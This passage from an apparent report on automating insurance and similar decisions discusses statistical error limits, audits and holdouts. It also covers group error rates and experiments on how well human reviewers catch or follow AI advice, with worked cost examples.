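The improvement is large, but 10% is a loose limit for work in which, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, a single wrong amount can be a critical error. The limit also applies to individual fields, not whole documents. An invoice with ten approved fields, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, would have a 65% chance of containing at least one error. The test was also too small to support a very strict limit. Each model extracted fewer than 1,900 fields from the synthetic invoices, so even if every field were correct, the test would only show an error rate below about 0.16%.

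The study gives insurers a reason not to rely on a language model's own confidence in its summary of a patient's records. If, according to the summary, the patient has not tried physiotherapy, the insurer could check its payment records for physiotherapy before letting the software refuse a scan.

### Evidence that goes out of date

An insurer can correct for some kinds of drift by reweighting its test data. If it starts receiving more requests from older patients but the right answer for any given request stays the same, it can give older patients more weight. Bai and Jin extend their guarantees to changes of this kind. Reweighting does not help when the insurer rewrites its criteria, because the old answers may now be wrong.

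The insurer can get new evidence of the error rate from random audits, in which a person checks a fixed share of automated decisions drawn by lot. Staff should not choose the files themselves, because checking only the decisions that looked suspicious would not give the error rate for the rest.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses such audits to determine when software may approve or block payments alone. The software gives each payment a fraud score. It can approve low-scoring payments and block high-scoring ones, and analysts review those in between. But the software may act on a range of scores only if recent audits support it:

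upper bound on the error rate + (allowance for drift × average age of the audits) ≤ limit

The allowance for drift is the most the organization thinks the error rate could rise in each period, such as a day. In one example, analysts had audited 6,643 online payments in the low-scoring range and found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, well above the observed rate, partly because the method tests many thresholds repeatedly over time. The limit was 2% and there was no allowance for drift, so the software could approve payments in this range. That day it approved 2,777, of which 41 later proved fraudulent, or 1.48%. Analysts reviewed 490 other payments and audited 308 of the automatic approvals.

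The audits were 15 days old on average. An allowance of 0.02 percentage points a day would have added about 0.3 points to the upper bound and taken it over the limit, so analysts would have had to review those payments.

Deng applied the method to three public datasets, with these average results:

| Payments | Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | Automation rate with no drift allowance | Payments reviewed by a person | Automation rate if the allowance uses 2.5% of the limit per period |
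|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| Card payments | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The periods differ in length (a day for online purchases and an hour for card payments), so the figures in the last column are not comparable across datasets. The automation and review rates add up to more than 100% because people audit some automated payments. For online purchases, when 5% of payments were audited, analysts had to review 27.0% of all payments because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced their share to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6% because the audits took so much work.

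Whether the method keeps the error rate below the limit depends on the allowance for drift, which the organization has to choose before it sees the audit results. In simulations where the true error rate had drifted above the limit, the method authorized unsafe automation up to 99.96% of the time with no allowance for drift, and up to 61% of the time with an allowance of half the true drift. Deng also simulated the audits and the delays, so the study doesn't show how real analysts would perform. Limiting the number of errors doesn't limit their cost either. Among automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions.

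A stricter limit takes longer to check, so the evidence is more likely to be out of date by the time there is enough of it. If the invented insurer audits 10% of its 4,000 automated decisions each month, it can collect the 300 error-free cases needed for a 1% limit in under a month. Collecting the 3,000 needed for a 0.1% limit would take seven and a half months, and the insurer's criteria may well change in that time.

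### Error rates that differ between groups

Suppose that, of the 4,000 requests the invented insurer automates at a threshold of 95, 3,600 are for scans and 400 are for psychiatric care, with 18 errors among the scans and 22 among the psychiatric requests. The overall error rate is 1%, which passed the test against a 2% limit, but the rate is 0.5% for scans and 5.5% for psychiatric care.

Learn-Then-Test can enforce several limits at once. The insurer calculates a p-value for each group and uses the largest, so a threshold passes only if it passes for every group. With 400 psychiatric requests and a 2% limit, a threshold would pass only if the software made no more than three errors. A group with fewer than about 150 requests could not pass even with no errors, so people would have to keep deciding those cases until the insurer had more data. The insurer also has to think of the right groups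 in advance.

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) studied donated kidneys and found large differences of this kind. In the United States, compatible patients are offered a kidney in a fixed order of priority. Nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors are never transplanted, partly because they deteriorate while the offers continue. The organizations that place the kidneys sometimes skip patients in this order, which may save a kidney but is unfair to those patients.

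The system predicts whether a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers treated wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal order as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, so a kidney should stay in the order if its chance of early acceptance is at least two-thirds. Two models made of readable rules each give a 99% confidence interval for this chance. A model recommends a decision only if its whole interval is on one side of two-thirds. The system refers the kidney for human review if the models' recommendations conflict or neither model makes one.

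The system resolved 20,181 (93.5%) of the 21,574 kidney cases held back for testing. When both models recommended the same decision, it matched what had actually happened in 85% of cases. When only one model made a recommendation, it matched in 57% or 61% of cases, depending on the model. A more complex model, standing in for the human reviewers, was right on 70% of the referred cases. The system had therefore kept some cases that were harder to predict than those it referred.

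These figures imply a selective error rate of about 19% across all the resolved kidneys. The rate can be this high because the system tests which decision has the lower expected cost, not whether that decision will turn out right. A kidney with a 75% chance of early acceptance should stay in the normal order, even though a quarter of such decisions will be wrong.

Pollack and colleagues then had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the system's 113 rules with published medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to doctors and considering the opposite decision for eight. If its advice were sound, 17,471 of the 20,181 kidneys would remain eligible for automation. It flagged 32% of the kidneys for which only one model had made a recommendation and 10% of those on which both models agreed. But doctors have yet to verify this hypothetical exercise, so it doesn't show that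 the 17,471 decisions are safe to automate.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The kidney records show which organs patients and their doctors accepted, but not which would have worked. Six of the eight rules that the agent questioned concerned sudden kidney injury in the donor. Doctors had often turned down such kidneys, but some recent studies suggest that the injury alone does not necessarily make a transplant fail sooner. A model that copied the old refusals perfectly would score as accurate even if many of those refusals were mistakes.

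Insurers have the same problem with applicants they refuse. An insurer sees the claims of a risky driver it wrongly accepts, but if it wrongly refuses a safe driver, it never learns how few claims she would have made. The customer records it uses to train new models will also contain little information about people like her.

More data of the same kind cannot fill this gap. Deng proves a version of this for payments whose outcomes are not yet known. The records so far can be identical whether all the automated decisions with unknown outcomes are right or all of them are wrong. No calculation from those records can distinguish the two cases, so any guarantee needs an assumption about the missing outcomes. The same reasoning applies to refused applicants.

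A random audit is enough when a person can find the right answer in the file. For example, a doctor can check a refused scan against the patient's records and the plan's criteria. But no file shows how many accidents a refused driver would have had. To estimate that, the insurer needs a random holdout, a small group of randomly chosen cases in which it does not follow the software's decision. It could insure some applicants the software would refuse and count their claims.

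Suppose the software predicts that 20% of the drivers it refuses would make a claim within a year. The insurer accepts 300 of them at random, and 24 (8%) make a claim. The true rate for the whole refused group is then probably between 5% and 12%, so the software has overestimated their risk.

Holdouts cost the insurer money when the software was right, because it takes on bad risks. The result also takes a year to arrive, and drift may have made it out of date by then. Holdouts are easier to defend when chance gives someone a benefit than when it takes one away. An insurer can reasonably accept a few hundred extra drivers at random, but it should not refuse surgery at random to learn the outcome. Life insurers use a milder form, requiring a medical exam from a random share of the applicants whom software would excuse.

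## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors: controlled experiments

At the invented insurer, human review was worth paying for if reviewers caught half of the software's errors, but not if they caught only a tenth. Researchers can measure this share in experiments by giving people advice on cases with known answers, making some of it wrong, and counting how often they reject the wrong advice.

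### Why supervision may weaken as software improves

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to expect poor results long before modern AI. Designers of industrial plants automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators an arbitrary set of remaining tasks. Operators usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary running because something has already gone wrong, but people lose skills they no longer practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

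She also wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it decides better than its staff, she argued, the staff have little basis for overruling it.

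Some of this applies poorly to insurance. A plant operator may have seconds to understand a failure, but a request for a scan can wait while a doctor reads the records. The loss of skill and attention is easier to imagine in a claims department, where a reviewer who sees only referrals may forget what an ordinary request looks like.

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI. Her "automation conundrum" is that the more a system automates, and the more reliably it works, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when needed. AI adds to the problem because even its developers may not know which features of a case it relies on, and an update can change the weaknesses a reviewer has learned to watch for.

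Final decisions can improve even when reviewers become less careful, if the software makes fewer errors. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's old software was wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers caught half of those errors, so 5% of final decisions were wrong. Its new software is wrong in only 2% of cases, but reviewers relax and catch only a tenth of the errors, so 1.8% of final decisions are wrong. Patients are better off, but at $40 a review, preventing one error now costs $20,000 instead of $800.

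Reviewers may not realize that they have become less vigilant. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. An insurer that asks its reviewers whether they check files properly could therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

### Clinicians who received wrong advice, or none

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to medical review. Several of the same researchers had reported in 2023 that wrong AI predictions could lead clinicians to wrong diagnoses. In the new experiment, they tested whether this harm disappears if the software withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong.

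The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of them working in hospital medicine, and showed each one nine cases based on real patients who had trouble breathing. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can all cause this, alone or together, and each has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three separate treatment decisions for each patient. The researchers compared these decisions with diagnoses that several physicians had reached from the full records.

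Each clinician decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the software's score for all three conditions, right or wrong. The remaining 134 saw only some of the scores, with the others replaced by a message that the model "defers to you." The researchers knew the right answers, so they could withhold every wrong score. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the withheld scores, because no real system would identify all its errors perfectly. The table covers only the conditions for which the software's score was wrong or would have been withheld.

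| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores led clinicians to give more unneeded treatment and miss more needed treatment. Withholding those scores removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had without AI. Overall accuracy recovered only partly, though the remaining gap from the 62% they had achieved without AI could be due to chance.

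The clinicians seem to have assumed that a condition was absent if the software didn't list it, although they had to tick a box confirming that they understood otherwise. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions still on the screen came to mind more easily than the missing one. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may help, but the clinicians who had it were also older, more often male and more likely to be physicians.

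The comparison with unaided work is less reliable because the cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ones. The researchers also discovered afterward a problem in how the survey had selected its first cases. The comparison between showing and withholding scores is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the scores or not.

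This result matters for automation with referral because calculations of its benefit usually assume that a person decides a referred case as well as they would without the software. That may hold when the software refers a whole case. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, the software gave either its full output or nothing, and withholding advice reduced the harm from wrong advice. But an insurer's software might confirm that a request for back surgery meets two criteria and leave a third, such as failed physiotherapy, to the reviewer. If the reviewer takes the blank to mean that the third criterion isn't met, the patient is wrongly denied surgery. It might be safer for the software to refer the whole file without comment, though the experiment didn't test this.

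### People checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people can check answers in subjects they do not know. They hired ordinary online workers to judge an AI's answers to questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They told the workers that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on exactly three-quarters of the questions.

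In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. They gave their own answer, questioned a chatbot for several minutes, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI's original answers.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI had originally answered wrong, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer to it. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 the chatbot had switched to the right answer by itself. Another 12 people had pressed the wrong button, used other knowledge or learned nothing useful. The remaining 40, about a fifth of all participants, had made progress by questioning the chatbot, usually by drawing out a contradiction. The overall score implies that participants also gave wrong answers on roughly 100 questions where the AI had been right.

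These participants had only a few minutes per question and no outside sources. The second study gave 106 British freelancers about 20 minutes of online research for each of 48 questions, spread over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning for each question, and the answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Research made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

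The models date from 2023, and much better ones now exist, but they aren't necessarily easier to check. Reviewers can catch some errors by noticing when a chatbot contradicts itself, but Recchia and colleagues point out that this would fail with a model that was consistently wrong. They also reanalyzed a more hopeful experiment from 2022 by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot had beaten both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and copying the chatbot when they didn't. This helps less as software becomes able to answer the questions its reviewers can answer.

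### Why people with software can do worse than software alone

A reviewer changes the software's accuracy in two ways, by correcting wrong answers and by spoiling right ones. Let a be the software's accuracy, k the share of its right answers that the reviewer keeps, and r the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. Then

accuracy after review = a × k + (1 − a) × r

and review improves on the software only if

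(1 − a) × r > a × (1 − k)

The left side is the reviewer's gain and the right side is the loss. When software is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors gains 12.5 points, so review improves accuracy if the reviewer spoils fewer than one in six right answers. When software is right 98% of the time, as at the invented insurer, spoiling just over 1% of the right answers cancels the gain from correcting half the errors. As software improves, reviewers must be much more careful about when they overrule it.

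Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both shares in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one study, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from GPT-5. In another, 100 people tried to find the missing panel in grids of abstract patterns, 80 of them with AI help. The researchers picked questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. They varied what people saw besides the AI's answer, with 20 people in each group.

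| Task and what people saw | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Patterns, answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
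| Patterns, answer and AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | About 57% |

On the logic questions, the AI alone scored 60%. People who saw only its answer gained 11 points by correcting errors but lost 22.5 by changing right answers to wrong ones, so they would have done better by copying the AI. Those who saw its explanation gained 19 points and lost 6.5, and were the only logic group to beat the AI, though they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

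Recchia and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks and to gain in tasks that involved creating something. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. The overall loss disappeared when the researchers counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may not be inherent to combining people with AI.

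Most of the later results are consistent with this. On law and medicine, the AI alone did better than the online workers, whether or not they had its help. On the pattern puzzles, people without AI got only 24.6% right, and no group with AI did noticeably better than the 60% the AI got alone. The logic questions with explanations are an exception, but that result comes from a group of 20 people.

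The pattern is another reason for insurers to compare people and software case by case, as Raghu and colleagues did. If the software is better than doctors at approving routine scans, asking doctors to check every approval takes up their time and may make the decisions worse.

### Professionals who barely responded to a score

People in these experiments often followed wrong advice, but professionals at work sometimes ignore advice almost completely. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment in the admissions office of a selective US university during the 2021–22 cycle. The officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10 that estimated, based on past decisions, how likely the applicant was to be admitted.

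The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy, which gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. If the officers relied on the scores, applicants shown with the higher of their two scores should have been admitted more often. Their chance of admission was only 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

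However, the university admitted very few applicants, which limits what the experiment can rule out. Among applicants whose two scores differed, it admitted about 4.0% when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The two scores were also often close, so for many officers, seeing one instead of the other changed the number only slightly.

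Lee and colleagues measured only whether the score changed the admissions officers' decisions. Admissions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment does not show that the officers caught errors. An officer who ignores the score avoids its mistakes but gains nothing when it is right. An insurance reviewer who ignored the system's output would provide an independent second opinion, and the insurer would need to know how good that opinion was.

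Court judges behave similarly. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. They concluded that the software has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override it. There is little evidence on when those overrides improve decisions.

Reviewers don't always override the right decisions. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a child-welfare hotline by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which workers were less likely to follow the software when its displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also cite research on a Kentucky bail reform, where judges overrode the recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring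 an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A high override rate therefore shows that reviewers don't simply accept every recommendation, but an insurer still has to check whether they override the right ones.

### From an experiment to a claims department

The participants in these experiments were hospital clinicians, online workers and admissions officers, whose training and incentives differ from those of the people insurers employ. An insurance doctor, for example, works for the company that pays and judges whether the plan's criteria cover the care, rather than what care the patient needs, as a hospital clinician would.

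The software in these experiments was also wrong far more often than an insurer would accept. It was wrong on 40% of the questions in the two larger studies by Cohen and colleagues and on 25% of those in Recchia and colleagues' studies. In half of the cases that the clinicians decided with AI, at least one of its predictions was wrong or flagged as potentially harmful. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer would encounter an average of one error in every 50 files. If Bainbridge is right about attention, people will catch a smaller share of such rare errors than they did in the experiments.

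The tasks were short, too. The clinicians' survey took about 20 minutes, and there were only ten logic questions. Nobody worked with a reliable system for months, so the experiments couldn't show whether people would get bored or lose skills over that time. The freelancers worked for several weeks, but they had 20 minutes for each question, and insurance reviewers may have much less. Patients suing the insurer Cigna allege that its doctors spent only seconds on each refusal.

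Other differences could make real reviewers better than online survey volunteers at catching errors. A working doctor has a license at stake and a sense of responsibility for the patient, whereas the volunteers face no consequences for mistakes about imaginary patients. Real reviewers can also call a patient's doctor or look for a missing record. It is hard to say how far these advantages would offset the boredom.

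An insurer could measure k and r for its own staff by running an experiment. It could take old requests on which a panel of doctors agrees and divide them at random between reviewers who see the software's advice, with its usual errors, and reviewers who do not. It would have to mix these files into the ordinary queue, because reviewers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully.

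### Ways to make reviewers catch more

A common proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the software's. Endsley explains that people tend to anchor on an AI's recommendation and then gather evidence with that answer in mind, so a reviewer who has already decided should be harder to sway.

Cohen and colleagues used this order in a third study, in which 27 people solved pattern puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer. The explanation did not raise it further, although it was followed by an increase in people's confidence. The more confident people had been in their own first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's when it differed. This reluctance protects people from wrong advice but also keeps them from taking good advice, and the AI in this study was about 76%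 accurate. Recchia and colleagues' participants also answered first. Neither study included a group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so neither measured the effect of answering first.

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave half of the participants a short AI-written case for each answer before the conversation began. These participants moved less toward the AI's answer and were right more often when it was wrong. Overall they scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The probabilities they gave were less accurate, because they trusted the AI less even though it was usually right. That trade-off may be acceptable for insurance denials. Software that proposes a refusal could also be required to present the best case for approval from the patient's records. The finding about the AI's wrong answers came from an analysis that the researchers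 had not planned, so an insurer should test it before relying on it.

The evidence for showing people the software's probabilities is weaker. In the pattern puzzles, people who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a written explanation. But the differences across all the groups fell just short of statistical significance, and these two groups had advice from different models. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities did no better than people who saw only the answer. Written explanations helped a great deal on the logic questions but not on the pattern puzzles. This may be because readers can check an explanation of a written argument against the text, while a description of shapes is harder to verify. If so, an explanation for refusing a scan would help most when it points to the page of the medical record that supports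 the refusal.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the pattern-puzzle answers would have been if the software had decided alone whenever its top answer was well ahead of the next, and people had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the software's probabilities and decided every case. The calculation was done afterward using the same people's answers, so a new test might show a smaller gain. The result suggests that probabilities can be more useful for choosing which cases go to a person than for advising the person on each one.

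Money and time have so far done little to improve reviewers' accuracy. Recchia and colleagues told half of the people in their first study about a possible £6 bonus, and it made no detectable difference. The bonus was unusual, though, because it depended on whether another AI could improve by imitating the person's questions. In the second study, they paid later recruits $15 for each correct answer. Among people given a list of points to check, later recruits scored 75% and earlier ones 72%. Among people without the list, the score stayed at 74%. The instructions changed at the same time as the payment, so the payment may not explain even this small rise.

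A lighter workload should in principle help reviewers catch errors. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that mental load makes automation bias worse. That finding doesn't show how much an insurer would gain by giving each reviewer 20 files a day instead of 40. Checking the system also adds to the load. Bainbridge mentions a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

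Reviewers may also need a better way to choose what to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on answers where they thought the AI was weak. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether this caught more errors. An insurer would still need random audits to catch errors where reviewers didn't expect them.

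To protect operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. She offered no measurements of the benefit. An insurer could do the equivalent by sending reviewers some ordinary requests without the software's advice. Their decisions on these requests would also show how accurate they are without the software, and so whether it is helping them.

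Another proposal is to plant errors in the queue to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. An insurer could reduce this risk by telling reviewers that some files are tests and revealing which ones after each decision. None of these experiments tested whether planted errors make people more careful, but an insurer could still use them to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 100, the insurer can be fairly sure that they catch between 21% and 40% of similar errors, and it can use that estimate in the cost formula instead of guessing a figure between a half and a tenth. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, however, or the measured rate may not apply to the real errors.

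## Whether people's trust follows a system's reliability: experiments and surveys

Most people who depend on automated decisions, including claims managers, doctors and patients, never review case files. They judge the software by what they have seen or heard of it. In some experiments people stopped using software that performed better than they did, and in others they followed a machine that had just failed in front of them. An insurer therefore can't assume that people's trust in automation shows how well it is working.

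### People who gave up on a better model

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with between 206 and 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They used details from real business-school students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same details.

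The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw how accurate the model was, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or for the model's, with one choice covering all ten. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth paid a dollar.

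The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. This also happened when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

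Someone who expected near-perfect forecasts and saw large errors has reason to lose some confidence in the model. But the choice should have depended on whether the model was better than the alternative, and people who saw both records had good evidence that it was. A claims manager would make a similar mistake if she withdrew software after it wrongly refused one claim, without checking how often her staff wrongly refuse claims.

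### A small amount of control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a way to make people accept an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked 288 people to predict 20 high school students' percentiles on a math test. They told participants that a model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Two other groups had the same choice but could change the model's forecasts within limits.

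| What people could change | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts also forecast more accurately than those who could not, mainly because more of them used the model. Those who could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 4.7 on average.

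In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that how much people were allowed to change the model's forecasts hardly affected their willingness to use it. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and kept their confidence in the model after it made mistakes. Limited adjustments also led to better long-term results than unlimited ones.

An insurer could use this finding by letting claims handlers change the software's repair estimates by up to 10%. Staff would probably resist the software less, and the limit would keep them from making good estimates much worse. But the finding also shows how an insurer could win trust without making its software safer. If people are as content with a very small power to intervene as with a large one, their contentment is little evidence that they can correct a serious error. A decision to refuse surgery can't be adjusted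 by 10%, so a reviewer needs the power to reverse it.

### People who preferred the algorithm, and people who followed a robot

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, which they named "algorithm appreciation". In their experiments, people made estimates, such as how popular a song would become, and then received advice. They gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who were less accurate as a result.

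*In AI We Trust — Too Much?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, includes a researcher's recollection of their work on emergency evacuations. When a fire alarm went off, a robot was waiting in a smoke-filled hallway to guide participants out. It had earlier led some of them to a wrong room. The researchers made it head away from the exit, and participants repeatedly followed it even though they could see the exit signs and the smoke.

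The columnist concludes that people trust technology too much because it usually works, and that they rarely trust it too little. Her evidence is that nobody calls for a ban on flying after a plane crash. The aversion experiments count against the second claim. Her column gives no figures for how many people followed the robot, so it is better evidence that people may keep relying on a machine after seeing it fail than of how often they do.

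### What might reconcile the findings

One difference is that participants in the appreciation experiments did not see the algorithm make mistakes before they used its advice, whereas the drop in the first aversion experiments came after people had watched the model's errors. This can't explain why people followed the robot, since some of them had already seen it fail. But they had little time to think and a moving guide in front of them. Following it was an act of reliance, which can continue after trust has gone. The business-school forecasters had no alarm to distract them and could compare the two records calmly.

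The form of the choice probably matters too. In the aversion experiments, people had to accept or reject a model for a whole series of forecasts. In the appreciation experiments, they could move part of the way toward the advice. The 2016 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues shows how large this difference can be. About two-thirds of one group refused to hand the decision over to the model. A fourth group, who saw every forecast by the model and could use it as much as they liked, stayed fairly close to it. Their answers were an average of 8.2 percentiles away from the model's, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's answers.

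Both tendencies could appear in the same claims department. Staff who oppose letting software decide claims alone might still accept most of the recommendations it shows them. An insurer that asked them only whether software should decide alone would think they were skeptical.

Expertise and confidence also affect how much people follow a system's advice. The confident puzzle solvers studied by Cohen and colleagues and the admissions officers studied by Lee and colleagues were reluctant to follow software. Neither study compared advice from software with the same advice from a person, so the reluctance may apply to advice in general.

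### Relying on software the right amount, in the wrong cases

Even people who rely on software about as often as they should can rely on it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They define a person's reliance level as

P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

This is how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree. Cases where they agree don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment.

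Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the software on 100 yes-or-no requests, and the software is right on 70 of them and she is right on 30. If she can't tell which are which, she should follow the software every time and get 70 right. If she instead follows it on a random 70 because it is right 70% of the time, she can expect to get only 58 right (49 by following the software and nine by trusting herself). But if the files contain enough evidence to tell these cases apart, she could follow the software only on the 70 it gets right and get all 100 right.

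A reliance level of 70% is therefore too low in the first situation and ideal in the second. Guo and colleagues call the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely "reliance loss," and the loss from following it in the wrong cases "discrimination loss." In the second situation, a reviewer who still chose at random which 70 cases to follow the AI on would have no reliance loss, and all 42 of her errors would be discrimination loss.

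This distinction explains an apparent contradiction in earlier research. In several experiments, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the advice more often. But most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too often. Both can be true if people have trouble recognizing when the AI is wrong. Guo and colleagues applied their method to three well-known experiments and found sources of loss that the original interpretations had missed.

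The remedies also differ. If reviewers misjudge the software's accuracy, the insurer can show them the software's results on held-out cases. If they know its accuracy but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, Guo and colleagues suggest better incentives or a better presentation of the evidence. An insurer can't tell which problem it has by asking staff in a questionnaire how much they trust the software.

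### How many insurers use AI

Patients and policyholders can't match their trust to an AI system's record unless they know that an insurer uses AI and how well it works. The main public evidence comes from state regulators' surveys of US insurers, and the headline figures are easy to misread. For example, 84% of health insurers use AI for some purpose, which could be marketing, but IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* reported that 84% use it for "sensitive processes, including prior authorisation."

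The article also compared this figure with 88% for car insurers and 70% for property insurers, which both include companies that were only planning or exploring the use of AI. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025), gives figures on the same basis for all four lines of insurance.

| Insurance | Insurers surveyed | Use, plan to use or plan to explore AI | Do generalized linear models count as AI? |
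|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 93 | 92% | Yes |
| Car | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | 161 | 58% | Yes |

The surveys still aren't fully comparable. An insurer that used only generalized linear models would count as an AI user in the health survey but not in the car survey. The car survey, NAIC's *Private Passenger Auto Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* (2022), also came out more than two years before the health report.

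Both car and home insurers commonly use AI for claims. Hilton's *NAIC survey* reports that most of the car insurers named claims, followed by marketing and fraud detection, and only a minority named underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) or pricing. Among the home insurers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*, 54% named claims, 47% underwriting and marketing, 42% fraud detection and 35% pricing.

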